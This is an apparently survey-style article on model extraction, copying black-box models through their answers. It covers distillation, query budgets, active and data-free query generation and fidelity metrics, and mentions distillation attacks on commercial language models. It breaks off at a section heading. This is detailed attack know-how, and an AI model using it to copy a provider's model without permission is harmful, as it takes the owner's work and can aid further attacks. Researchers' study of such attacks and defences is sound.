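# Copying a black-box model from few queries and little data: extraction, distillation and the limits of imitation

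## Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but cannot look inside. The copier sends the model inputs, records its outputs and trains a second model to reproduce them. Any company that sells predictions over the internet is vulnerable to this to some degree. Its customers never receive the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, but they can use the answers they buy as training examples for a copy.

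The victim is the model under attack, and the student is the model the copier trains. Papers also call the victim the target, oracle or teacher, and the student the surrogate, substitute, clone or thief. The copier has black-box access, meaning it can see the victim's outputs but not its weights, training data or gradients (the slopes used to adjust the weights during training).

The basic loop has four steps. First, the copier picks inputs x₁, …, x_B, where B is the query budget, the number of inputs the copier may send. Second, the victim V returns an answer V(xᵢ) to each. Third, the copier trains the student on the pairs (xᵢ, V(xᵢ)), adjusting its weights little by little to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the student's answers move away from the recorded ones. Fourth, the copier tests the student on new inputs. The victim's answers serve as labels, so nobody has to label the data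 by hand. Many attacks repeat the loop, using the half-trained student to choose the next inputs. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the copying of language models into the same four stages. The six attacks it compares differ in how they pick queries and how they train the student, but they all exchange queries and answers with the victim in the same way.

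Much of the evidence about this loop comes from experiments on small images. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 test attacks on image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed set of classes, and 38 of those use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Results on these models are a reasonable guide to how the methods work, but a weaker guide to what copying a large commercial model would cost.

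### From distillation to extraction

Training one network on another's outputs began as a way of making models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted a model small enough to serve many users but with the accuracy of a large network, or of several networks averaged together, and they named the technique distillation. They argued that the probabilities a large model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. A classifier gives some probability to every class, so a photograph of a BMW gets a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a much smaller one of being a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities show how the large model generalises, and a label that gives only the correct class omits them.

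"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. When trained this way without any images of 3s, it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Raising a single number, its bias towards the class "3", increased this to 98.6%, though that figure is flattering because the correction was chosen on the test set itself. What the smaller network learned about 3s came from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. This is encouraging for a copier with few queries, because a detailed answer about one input is informative about others.

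Hinton and colleagues owned both networks. An owner can distil on the original training data, send as many inputs as the hardware allows, and read the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. An outsider usually has none of these advantages. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, distinguish extraction from distillation by the outsider's lack of access to the training set. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a distillation method suits an outsider only if it needs nothing but the teacher's outputs and starts after the teacher has been trained. An outsider may also lack permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as routine when a laboratory shrinks its own models, but accuses three Chinese competitors of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own.

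The outsider's version took its modern form with Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using as victims models that they had trained in their own accounts. Their simplest case needs no training loop. A logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions, takes an input x with d features and returns the probability

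p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w holds one weight per feature and β is a constant. Rearranged, this reads ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer p therefore supplies one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent inputs are enough to solve for the whole model. On their two-class datasets this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At the minimum price Google then set, 50 cents per thousand queries, such a theft cost less than ten cents.

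Tramèr and colleagues copied two logistic regressions from Amazon's live service with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees from BigML's with 1,150 and 4,013. Every copy matched its victim on all the inputs they tested. Neural networks can't be solved as directly, so for a small one with 2,225 unknown weights they used gradient descent, the gradual adjustment used in the basic loop. The copy matched the victim on 98.17% of test inputs with 1,112 queries, and on 99.96% with 11,125.

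### Two uses for a copy

A copier may want a substitute for the original model, either to avoid its fees or to compete with it without paying to gather data and train a model from scratch. Services that recover their training costs by charging per query are especially vulnerable, because the number of queries needed to copy a logistic regression depends on its number of features, not on how much data it was trained on.

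The other aim is what the security literature calls reconnaissance, which means copying the victim in order to study it. Many attacks work best with full access to a model's weights, and the copier has full access to the student's. A spammer can use the student to find messages that pass as legitimate, then send them to the real filter. Tramèr and colleagues give a privacy example with a face-recognition model covering 40 people. Reconstructing one recognisable face by querying the victim directly took about 20,600 queries, so all 40 would have needed around 800,000. They copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy, with no visible loss of quality.

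These aims call for different copies. A substitute product should give correct answers and need not repeat the victim's mistakes, but a stand-in must reproduce them, or what the copier learns from it will not apply to the victim.

### Scarce data, scarce queries, scarce information

In practice, anyone copying a model lacks at least one of three things that together would make copying easy: the model's training set, unlimited queries, and full output probabilities for every input.

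The copier may not have real data. Oliynyk and colleagues grade the copier's data by how close it is to the victim's: samples from the same distribution, samples for the same problem but from another source, unrelated samples, and no data at all. In few-shot extraction, the copier has a small amount of data resembling the victim's, while in data-free extraction the copier has to generate every input artificially.

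Queries cost money and attract attention. Most of the image experiments in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues use fewer than 50,000 queries. Each answer can also contain little information, since a service may return only a single word instead of a full list of probabilities.

A copier can often make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. Data-free attacks usually need millions of queries. When Tramèr and colleagues discarded the probabilities and used only class names, some of their attacks needed up to 100 times more queries. Extra data can also reduce the number of queries needed, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) showed on CIFAR-10 in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. With 4,000 queries and ordinary training, their student reached 86.51% accuracy. With 250 queries it reached 87.98%, because they also trained it on many images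 that they never sent to the victim, using a method that lets the student guess the labels. These were the victim's own training images with the labels removed, which few outsiders would have. Still, a "query-efficient" attack may simply be one that assumes plentiful data, so a query count means little unless it is reported with the amount of data the attacker had and the detail in the victim's answers.

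### What comes back from a query

Suppose a victim model assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog. It can return these probabilities in several forms.

A soft label is the full list of probabilities. A hard label is only the top class, here "cat". A top-k list gives the k highest-ranked items in order but without scores, so for k = 2 it is "cat, fox". Recommendation and search systems naturally return lists like this. A chatbot returns text. Its language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but a text-only service returns only the selected tokens, without the probabilities.

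With 1,000 classes, a hard label carries at most about 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one class. An ordered list of five classes carries up to about 50 bits. A soft label can carry far more, depending on how many decimal places the service returns.

The extra detail does not always help much, however. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image model trained on a billion Instagram pictures, once using all 1,000 probabilities per answer and once using only the five largest. With about 130,000 queries and the larger of their two student networks, the victim's top class was among the student's five best guesses for 86.36% of test images when the student learned from all the probabilities, and 86.67% when it learned from five. Some services also return explanations with their predictions. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji,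 Bolot and Gambs (2020) use one kind, a slightly altered input that would have changed the decision. Each query then yields a second labelled example close to the boundary between classes.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

To train on soft labels the copier needs a measure of distance between two lists of probabilities. Write p for the victim's list and q for the student's. The cross-entropy is

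H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

summed over the classes. It is large when the student gives low probability to a class that the victim rates highly. Its smallest possible value, at q = p, is not zero but the victim's own uncertainty, H(p, p). Subtracting that floor gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p, p).

The divergence is zero exactly when the two lists are the same. The floor does not depend on the student, so training on either quantity moves the weights in the same direction.

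If the victim's output is p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a student's is q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three terms of the KL divergence are 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.236, 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.081 and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.069, and their sum is about 0.085. The cross-entropy is about 0.887, and the lowest value a student could reach, the entropy of p, is about 0.802.

With a hard label, the copier learns only which class the victim ranked first, and treats the answer as (1, 0, 0). The cross-entropy reduces to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. This loss is positive even though the student already picks the right class, and it keeps falling as the student's probability for that class rises past the victim's 0.7 to 1. The loss also doesn't depend on the order of the other classes. If the student swaps fox and dog and outputs (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), its hard-label loss is still 0.693, but its KL divergence rises from 0.085 to about 0.126.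 Training on text usually applies the hard-label loss to each token. A top-k list has no probabilities to match, so training on it requires a loss based on order.

Even soft labels are hard to learn from when the victim model is very confident. Hinton and colleagues point out that one handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. This difference is informative but barely affects the cross-entropy. They therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. Someone who receives all the probabilities but not the logits can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. At T = 2, the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become roughly (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). This method can't recover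 small probabilities that the service has rounded to zero.

### Accuracy, agreement and functional equivalence

A low loss on the recorded answers does not settle whether the copy is good. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three ways a copy can be good. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the student gives the correct answer. Agreement, which they and many others call fidelity, is the share on which the student gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. Functional equivalence is much stricter and requires the student and victim to give the same output on every possible input, including ones that no user would ever send.

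If a victim model is right on 60 of 100 test inputs, a student that agrees with it on 98 of them can be right on at most 62, because it repeats at least 38 of the victim's 40 mistakes. A second student that is right on 90 inputs can agree with the victim on at most 70, since both can be right on at most 60 and share a wrong answer on at most 10. The second student would sell better, but it would be a poor guide to what the victim does.

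Liu and colleagues copied a language model with 70 billion weights into one with 8 billion, using 1,000 queries per attack. They measured the copy's accuracy on six standard tests. They also measured its likeness to the larger model by comparing the wording of their answers to open-ended prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The Model Leeching attack reached 61.05% accuracy and a likeness of 0.073. QEDKS, which collects complete replies and asks follow-up questions, had a lower accuracy of 59.10% but a likeness of 0.349, the highest of the six attacks. Model Leeching strips each reply down to the bare answer before training, which probably explains the difference in likeness. The smaller model was already a capable chatbot before the first query and would have passed part of the tests anyway, so its accuracy doesn't come entirely from copying.

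Two accurate models often agree even if neither was copied from the other, because both are usually right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. In one of the best results in Jagielski and colleagues, on a set of house-number photographs, the student agreed with the victim on 97.61% of test images. But the victim was 97.36% accurate and the student 97.07%, so the two had to agree on at least about 94.4% whatever the student had taken from the victim. Agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline such as the control Stanton and colleagues propose, which is to train a second student in the same way from a different, independent teacher and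 check whether the first student matches the original teacher any better than the second does.

They also found that accuracy and agreement can move in opposite directions. They distilled a network into another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. As they added artificial images to the student's training set, it agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. The student had started out more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree on some images, so it lost that advantage as it imitated the teacher more closely.

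A copy may not fully agree with the victim even when it is trained on the same data in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues gave the student the victim's exact training set and training procedure on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and reached 93.4% agreement on the test images. The remaining disagreement came from the random starting weights, the random order of training examples, and small irregularities in the graphics chips. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum for a copier with this knowledge. The figure is better read as a result about one dataset, since Stanton and colleagues got more than 99% on plain MNIST digits. Even when agreement is high on test images, it can be far lower on other kinds of input.

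A student that learns from examples usually cannot achieve functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks give a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a copier may have to search nearly all of them to find that fraction. For a certain network of width 12 that reads 8-bit pixels, this takes on the order of 256⁴, or about four billion, queries. No copier can determine the exact weights from a model's answers, because different weights can compute the same function. With the usual type of neuron, for example, doubling the weights and bias entering a neuron and halving the weights leaving it does not change the network's outputs.

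A copier can calculate the weights of some models, such as logistic regression, directly instead of training a copy. Jagielski and colleagues do this for networks with one hidden layer, whose output is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease is where one neuron switches on or off, and the change of slope across it gives that neuron's weights up to sign. The method requires logits to 64-bit precision, which commercial services seldom provide. For larger models, direct calculation has so far recovered only part of the weights. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Carlini and colleagues used carefully designed queries in 2024 to recover some of the weights of production language models.

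## Choosing queries from a small or unrelated data pool

A copier without the victim's training data can still send images that other people have collected. Truong and colleagues tested how closely these images have to resemble the victim's own data. Their victim sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle with 95.5% accuracy. They trained a separate student with queries from each of three other public collections and tested every student on CIFAR-10.

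A student trained on CIFAR-100 images reached 93.5% accuracy. The best student reached 66.6% with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and 37.2% with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Guessing would score 10%. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, but both come from one larger set of tiny photographs, which makes the CIFAR-100 result less surprising. Truong and colleagues also blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN or MNIST images to vary the distance from CIFAR-10 gradually, and accuracy fell as the SVHN or MNIST share grew.

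A victim that read house numbers was much easier to copy. A student trained on its answers to completely random inputs reached over 84% accuracy on real SVHN photographs. Truong and colleagues suspect that digits are simple enough for a network to learn the necessary features even from noise. They conclude that almost any queries may work for an easy task, while a hard one needs a pool close to the original data, which may cost nearly as much to use as training a model from scratch. The CIFAR-10 victim was clearly harder to copy with a pool further from its original data, but with only two victims compared, the role of task difficulty is a plausible guess.

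### Drawing from a large public pool

If the copier doesn't know what the victim's data looked like, a very broad pool is the natural choice. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assumed a copier who doesn't know the victim's training data, its architecture or what its output classes mean. They sent the victim random images from a distribution different from its training data, trained a student on the returned probabilities, and got a copy that performed well. They said a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

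*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-tested the attack, lists some conditions that favoured the attacker: the victim always returns its full probabilities, and the student starts from a publicly available network already trained to recognise images. The query pool is ImageNet, a public collection of over a million photographs. The student is much less accurate without the probabilities. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) compares published attacks, including one that sent 100,000 unrelated images to a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.6% accuracy. The student reached 88.2% accuracy with soft labels (the full probabilities) and 53.6% with hard labels (only the top class).

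Orekondy and colleagues also tried to improve on random choice with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. One possible reward is the student's loss on the victim's answer, which leads the program to favour images on which the student still does badly. Reinforcement learning saved queries only in some settings. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the method, with that reward, as one of its two test attacks.

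### Uncertainty and coverage

*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) takes its selection rules from active learning, the study of which examples are worth paying someone to label. The copier first queries a small random batch, called the seed, and trains a student on the answers. The student then scores the remaining pool, the copier queries the images with the best scores, and the cycle repeats until the query budget runs out.

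Some scores measure the student's uncertainty. The usual choice is the entropy of its probabilities, H(q, q), which is about 1.08 for an uncertain prediction such as (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and 0.23 for a confident one such as (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). Another score uses DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an image that would change the student's answer. If that change is small, the image lies near a boundary between two of the student's classes.

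Uncertainty alone tends to select many similar images, since whatever confuses the student about one will confuse it about its neighbours. A coverage rule spreads the queries out. The k-centre rule repeatedly picks the image whose nearest already-chosen neighbour is furthest away:

next x = argmax over x in the pool of ( min over x′ already chosen of distance(x, x′) ).

Two photographs count as close if the student represents them similarly. Coverage has the opposite weakness, because it uses queries on unusual images that the student may already classify correctly. On image tasks, the best ActiveThief strategy combined the two, using DeepFool to make a shortlist and k-centre to choose from it.

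Pal and colleagues extracted image and text classifiers while querying only 10–30% of their public pools. An earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports that 30,000 queries gave on average 4.7 times the agreement of random noise on image tasks and 2.11 times on text tasks. Random noise is an easy baseline to beat, so the CIFAR-10 figures that Oliynyk and colleagues collected are more informative. With hard labels, ActiveThief reached 64.23% agreement after 10,000 queries, 78.36% after 30,000 and 84.99% after 120,000. With soft labels, it reached 77.29% after 10,000, close to the hard-label result for three times as many queries.

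All of these scores are computed from the student, which is inaccurate early in the attack. It may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and an uncertainty rule then skips the image that would have corrected it. Its measure of how similar two images are is equally unreliable. Oliynyk and colleagues compared a combined DeepFool and k-centre rule with random choice, using a pool of artificial images and three different victims. With 10,000 queries, the rule raised the student's accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 points. With 1,000 queries, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.2, and with 5,000, from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 3.3. They suggest that the seed in a small attack leaves the student too weak to rank the images. The smaller differences may also be noise, because against one victim random choice gave lower accuracy with 20,000 queries (69.01%) than with 5,000 (71.97%).

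A copier who knows the names of the victim's classes can choose images without relying on the student. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to compare those names with the names of ImageNet's classes, and drew more images from classes with similar names. With 100,000 queries, their student reached 94.37% on CIFAR-10, against the victim's 94.97%. Random draws from ImageNet did only 0.37 points worse, so the selection contributed little. ImageNet contains plenty of dogs, birds and ships, so a random draw also finds relevant pictures.

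### Blending a few real images

Sometimes the copier has a few hundred or a few thousand images that do resemble the victim's data. Sending each of them once uses up very little of the budget, so the problem is how to make more queries from them. Active Mixup, the method of Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks Are More Productive Teachers Than Human Raters*, makes them by blending pairs of images:

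x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ.

This averages the two images pixel by pixel, giving the first a weight of λ. Wang and colleagues used eleven values of λ from 0.3 to 0.7. Two thousand images form almost two million pairs, so the pool of candidates is very large. The attack then runs as follows.

1. The copier queries the original images and trains a first student on the answers.
2. The student classifies the blends. Its confidence in a blend is the probability of its top class.
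3. For each pair of originals, the copier keeps only the blend with the lowest confidence.
4. The copier queries the pairs whose remaining blends have the lowest confidence overall, and records the soft labels.
5. A new student trains on all the answers so far, and the copier returns to step 2 or stops.

An image that blends a horse and a ship has no correct label, so a human annotator could not label it usefully. The victim still returns probabilities for it, and these show how the victim behaves between the real images. When Wang and colleagues blended an image of an ice-hockey arena with one of a golf course, the victim's top prediction was a baseball field.

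When Wang and colleagues skipped the third step and took the blends with the lowest confidence, the student generally did worse than with random blends, because many of the chosen blends were near-copies of each other, such as two slightly different mixtures of the same pair.

A student copying a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.31% accuracy reached 68.09% with 2,000 real images alone. Adding 40,000 chosen blends raised this to 86.06%, and 160,000 raised it to 89.42%. Between 2,000 and 8,000 real images, halving the number of images meant doubling the number of blends queried to keep accuracy about the same. The student reached 86.56% with 8,000 real images and 10,000 blends, 86.29% with 4,000 and 20,000, and 86.06% with 2,000 and 40,000.

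Wang and colleagues also report that active choice halves the number of queries. Starting from 500 real images, a student trained on 80,000 actively chosen blends did about as well as one trained on 160,000 random blends. The size of that saving is doubtful, because they give the same accuracy, 85.18%, for 80,000 random blends and for 80,000 blends chosen actively in a single round. Some of the saving may come from choosing in several rounds, with a better student each time.

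The method also worked, though less well, with images from outside the victim's task. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, leaving out any that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. With 80,000 blends the student reached 83.03%, nearly five points below the 87.89% they got from 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, although they describe the two results as about the same. With CIFAR-10 pictures, between 10,000 and 20,000 blends were enough for 83%, so the unrelated images needed at least four times as many queries to reach the same accuracy.

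### Adding a conditional autoencoder

Active Mixup has to score a huge pool and train the student repeatedly. In *Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation*, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) avoid both by making exactly as many artificial images as they intend to query and training the student once.

The copier first queries the victim model for a hard label for each real image, then trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the labelled set. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a code of a few numbers (two, in these experiments) and one that rebuilds the image from that code. "Variational" means that training pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, so that a code drawn at random from that curve also decodes into a plausible image. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the class label, so the copier can generate new images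 of a chosen class, such as deer.

Next, the copier makes random blends and discards any in which one image accounts for at least 95%, because these add almost nothing to the original. It replaces them with autoencoder images, in equal numbers per class. Half of these come from codes drawn from the bell curve and resemble the real images. The other half come from codes spread evenly between −3 and 3, which makes unusual codes more common and is meant to cover cases missing from the small real set. The victim then supplies soft labels for all the images, and the student trains on them with the cross-entropy loss.

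The table compares the two methods. The student uses the victim's architecture on the first three datasets and a smaller one on the last two. Each cell shows the student's accuracy, followed by the victim's in brackets.

| Victim's task | Real images | Artificial images | Wang and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 24,000 | 98.74% (99.29%) | 98.91% (99.18%) |
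| Fashion-MNIST | 2,000 | 48,000 | 80.90% (90.80%) | 86.53% (90.15%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 74.60% (83.07%) | 76.17% (84.07%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 53.41% (69.08%) | 56.28% (69.08%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40.01% (52.02%) | 43.29% (52.02%) |

The newer method scores higher throughout, but the comparison is not entirely even. On CIFAR-10 its victim was a point more accurate, which accounts for some of the 1.57-point lead. No published Active Mixup figures existed for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so Nguyen and colleagues wrote their own version of the method. On Fashion-MNIST they reached 83.87% by querying only the 2,000 real images and training a half-size student in the ordinary way. That is higher than the figure for Active Mixup with 48,000 queries, so much of the lead there probably comes from how they trained the student.

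Simple blending accounts for most of the gain in both recipes. On CIFAR-10, with a half-size student, the 2,000 real images alone gave 58.96%. Adding blends raised this to 71.67%, and adding both kinds of autoencoder image raised it to 74.10%.

### Training on images that the victim never sees

Images the copier never sends to the victim can still help train the copy. The simplest way to use them is pseudo-labelling. A student trained on the victim's answers classifies the unqueried images, and the copier adds the student's most confident predictions to the training set as if the victim had made them. *Army of Thieves* (2023) does this with several students and sends the images they are uncertain about to the victim.

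Other attacks put the unqueried images directly into the loss. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes the version that Jagielski and colleagues used, which has roughly the form

L = Σ over queried x of H(V(x), S(x)) + w · Σ over unqueried x of ‖S(x) − g(x)‖².

Here S(x) is the student's list of probabilities and w sets the weight of the second sum. The guess g(x) is typically the average of the student's predictions for several slightly altered copies of x, such as crops and mirror images. The second sum trains the student to give the same answer for all versions of an image, which tends to move the boundaries between classes away from regions that contain many images.

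This is how Jagielski and colleagues got a useful CIFAR-10 student from 250 queries. According to the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, the same attack reached 90.63% accuracy and 91.39% agreement with the victim when it used 1,000 queries. With 4,000 queries, accuracy rose to 93.29% and agreement to 93.99%. The victim's own accuracy was 95.75%.

However, a pseudo-label contains no new information about the victim. If the student is confidently wrong, training on its own guess reinforces the error. If the victim is wrong about an unqueried image, the student has no way to learn that mistake. Pseudo-labels are therefore more useful for training a good classifier than for making a faithful replica.

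They also make it hard to say how much the copier has taken from the victim. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the reported success of extraction comes mostly from data the attacker already had, and that researchers should test attacks with little or no such data. This criticism applies well to the 250-query result, whose pool was the victim's own training images. One person could label 250 small pictures by hand in about an hour, and the same training method would work with those labels.

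### Which factors matter most

In "Attackers Can Do Better", Oliynyk and colleagues built three CIFAR-10 victims that return only hard labels and trained 180 students against each. They varied the student's architecture, the query pool, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and the selection method.

With few queries, the student's starting point mattered a lot. Using 1,000 images from the victim's own dataset, a small network trained from scratch agreed with the least accurate victim on 50.39% of test images, while ResNet-18, a standard image network pre-trained on ImageNet, reached 81.31%. The two students also differ in architecture, but at 45,000 queries they were almost level, at 90.61% and 91.71%, so pre-training probably explains most of the early gap. At small budgets, ResNet-18 sometimes beat the larger ResNet-34. Oliynyk and colleagues advise choosing an architecture that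 suits the amount and difficulty of the data instead of trying to match the victim's.

The pool mattered about as much. Queries came from one of three pools: the original CIFAR-10 images, CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, or artificial pictures from a public image generator. The victim had 93.61% accuracy and the student was a ResNet-18. With 1,000 randomly chosen queries, agreement was 82.50% for the original images, 71.49% for CINIC-10 and 66.32% for the artificial pictures. With 45,000 queries, the artificial pictures still gave only 77.28% agreement, lower than the original images gave with 1,000.

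A copier who tests the students on artificial images held back from training may not notice this shortfall. The students scored 93% or more on those images, but between 66% and 79% on real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10, which is harder than CIFAR-10, the held-back images instead underestimated the students' accuracy.

Agreement was also higher when the victim was more accurate. With original data and matching architectures, victims with accuracies of 91.76%, 93.61% and 97.14% had students that agreed with them on 90.61%, 93.50% and 96.84% of inputs. The students reproduced 95–98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21–51% of their mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues call the victim's accuracy a limiting factor, but agreement can exceed it. The house-number student of Jagielski and colleagues agreed with its victim slightly more often than the victim was right.

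Every earlier attack they found with fewer than 2,500 queries relied on the victim's own data. They managed without it. Their students, with the better selection methods, reached the following results from 1,000 hard labels:

| Query pool | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 images | 84.51% | 84.23% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.58% | 71.99% |
| Artificial images | 68.30% | 68.24% |

The last row counts as data-free extraction only in a narrow sense. The image generator had learned from real pictures, the copier had to know the class names to write prompts, and the student had already trained on ImageNet. These things are free to download, which makes the attack realistic, but they also mean that the student's ability comes only partly from the 1,000 queries.

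### Victims built on public models

A victim's owner often starts from a public pre-trained network too. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, asked whether that makes the victim easier to copy. They sent 5,000 random ImageNet pictures to each victim and received hard labels. Their student was ViT-L/16, a large public vision model, and they retrained only its last layer.

In the first set of experiments, the owners had also retrained only the last layer of a public network. The student agreed with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.28% of CIFAR-10 test images, and with a victim based on the smaller ResNet-18 on 73.20%. Agreement was also higher with the ViT-L/16 victim on photographs of indoor scenes (60.52% against 40.22%) and on Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects (62.94% against 46.23%). Raj and Varma's explanation is that almost all the knowledge in such a victim lies in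 the public part, which the copier can download. The copier then has to learn only the last layer, which by itself is little more than a logistic regression with several classes.

However, the victims also differed in accuracy. The ResNet-18 victim was only 80.74% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.61% for ViT-L/16, and its student surpassed it at 82.97%. A student built on a strong public model often corrects a weak victim's mistakes, which lowers its agreement with the victim.

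When the owners retrained every layer, the weaker victims improved, and on CIFAR-10 the ResNets became about as easy to copy as the transformers. A ResNet-34 victim's accuracy rose from 81.96% to 97.41%, and the student's agreement with it rose from 77.85% to 93.96%, about the same as the 94.01% for the small vision transformer ViT-S/16. On indoor scenes the transformers remained easier to copy, with 54–56% agreement against 41–49% for the ResNets. Agreement with the mid-sized transformer ViT-B/16 stayed at 91% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 46.79% to 53.96% on indoor scenes, so retraining every layer did not protect it either.

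## Generating queries when no data is available

A copier with no suitable images can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, and send its output to the victim. Because the generator has no real photographs to imitate, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong and colleagues, at about the same time, trained it to make images on which the student and the victim disagree. A recent survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), still counts generator-driven methods as central to data-free extraction. Later methods are easiest to understand as changes to this design. Truong and colleagues' version, Data-Free Model Extraction (DFME), is the simpler of the two.

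### A contest between generator and student

The generator G takes a list z of random numbers and returns an image x = G(z). The victim V and the student S both classify the image, and a loss L measures how far apart their answers are. Training adjusts the student's weights to make L smaller and the generator's weights to make it larger:

min over S, max over G, of the average over z of L(V(G(z)), S(G(z))).

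The student learns little from an image on which it already agrees with the victim. As the student learns to match the victim on one kind of image, the generator scores higher by producing another kind. DFME trains the generator and the student in turns, and one round goes as follows.

1. The copier generates 256 images, estimates how L would change if their pixels changed, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise L.
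2. The copier generates 256 new images, records the victim's probabilities for them, and adjusts the student's weights to lower L. It does this five times before returning to step 1.

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A GAN's generator tries to match a fixed set of real images, whereas the target in DFME changes whenever the student does. DFME also doesn't train its generator to make realistic images. Truong and colleagues show four images generated late in an attack on a CIFAR-10 victim and see no similarity to the victim's training images.

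### Estimating a gradient through the victim

The student's steps are ordinary training. The victim's answers are recorded numbers that don't depend on the student's weights, so the copier can compute how L changes with those weights without knowing the victim's internals.

The generator's step is harder. Changing the generator's weights θ changes the image, and a different image changes the answers of both models. By the chain rule,

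∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ.

The copier owns the generator, so it can compute the second factor exactly. The first factor is how the loss changes with each pixel. This depends partly on how the victim's output changes with each pixel, which the copier cannot calculate with only black-box access.

Both groups estimate it with forward differences. The copier moves the image a small step ε in a random direction u, queries the victim with both versions, and checks whether the loss rose or fell. With m random directions per image, the estimate is

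∇L(x) ≈ (1/m) Σ d · [(L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε] · uᵢ,

where each uᵢ has length 1 and d is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour picture. If a step of 0.001 raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0001, the slope along u is 0.1 and the generator should push the image in that direction. If the loss falls, it should push the opposite way. The factor d compensates for the fact that a single random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

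The copier makes this estimate for the image rather than the generator's weights because estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, and the image has only 3,072 pixel values while the generator has millions of weights. Both groups also apply the small step just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, so the altered image stays within the range the victim accepts. Steps this small may change the victim's probabilities only in distant decimal places, so the method needs soft labels, and coarse rounding would spoil the estimate.

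### What one round costs

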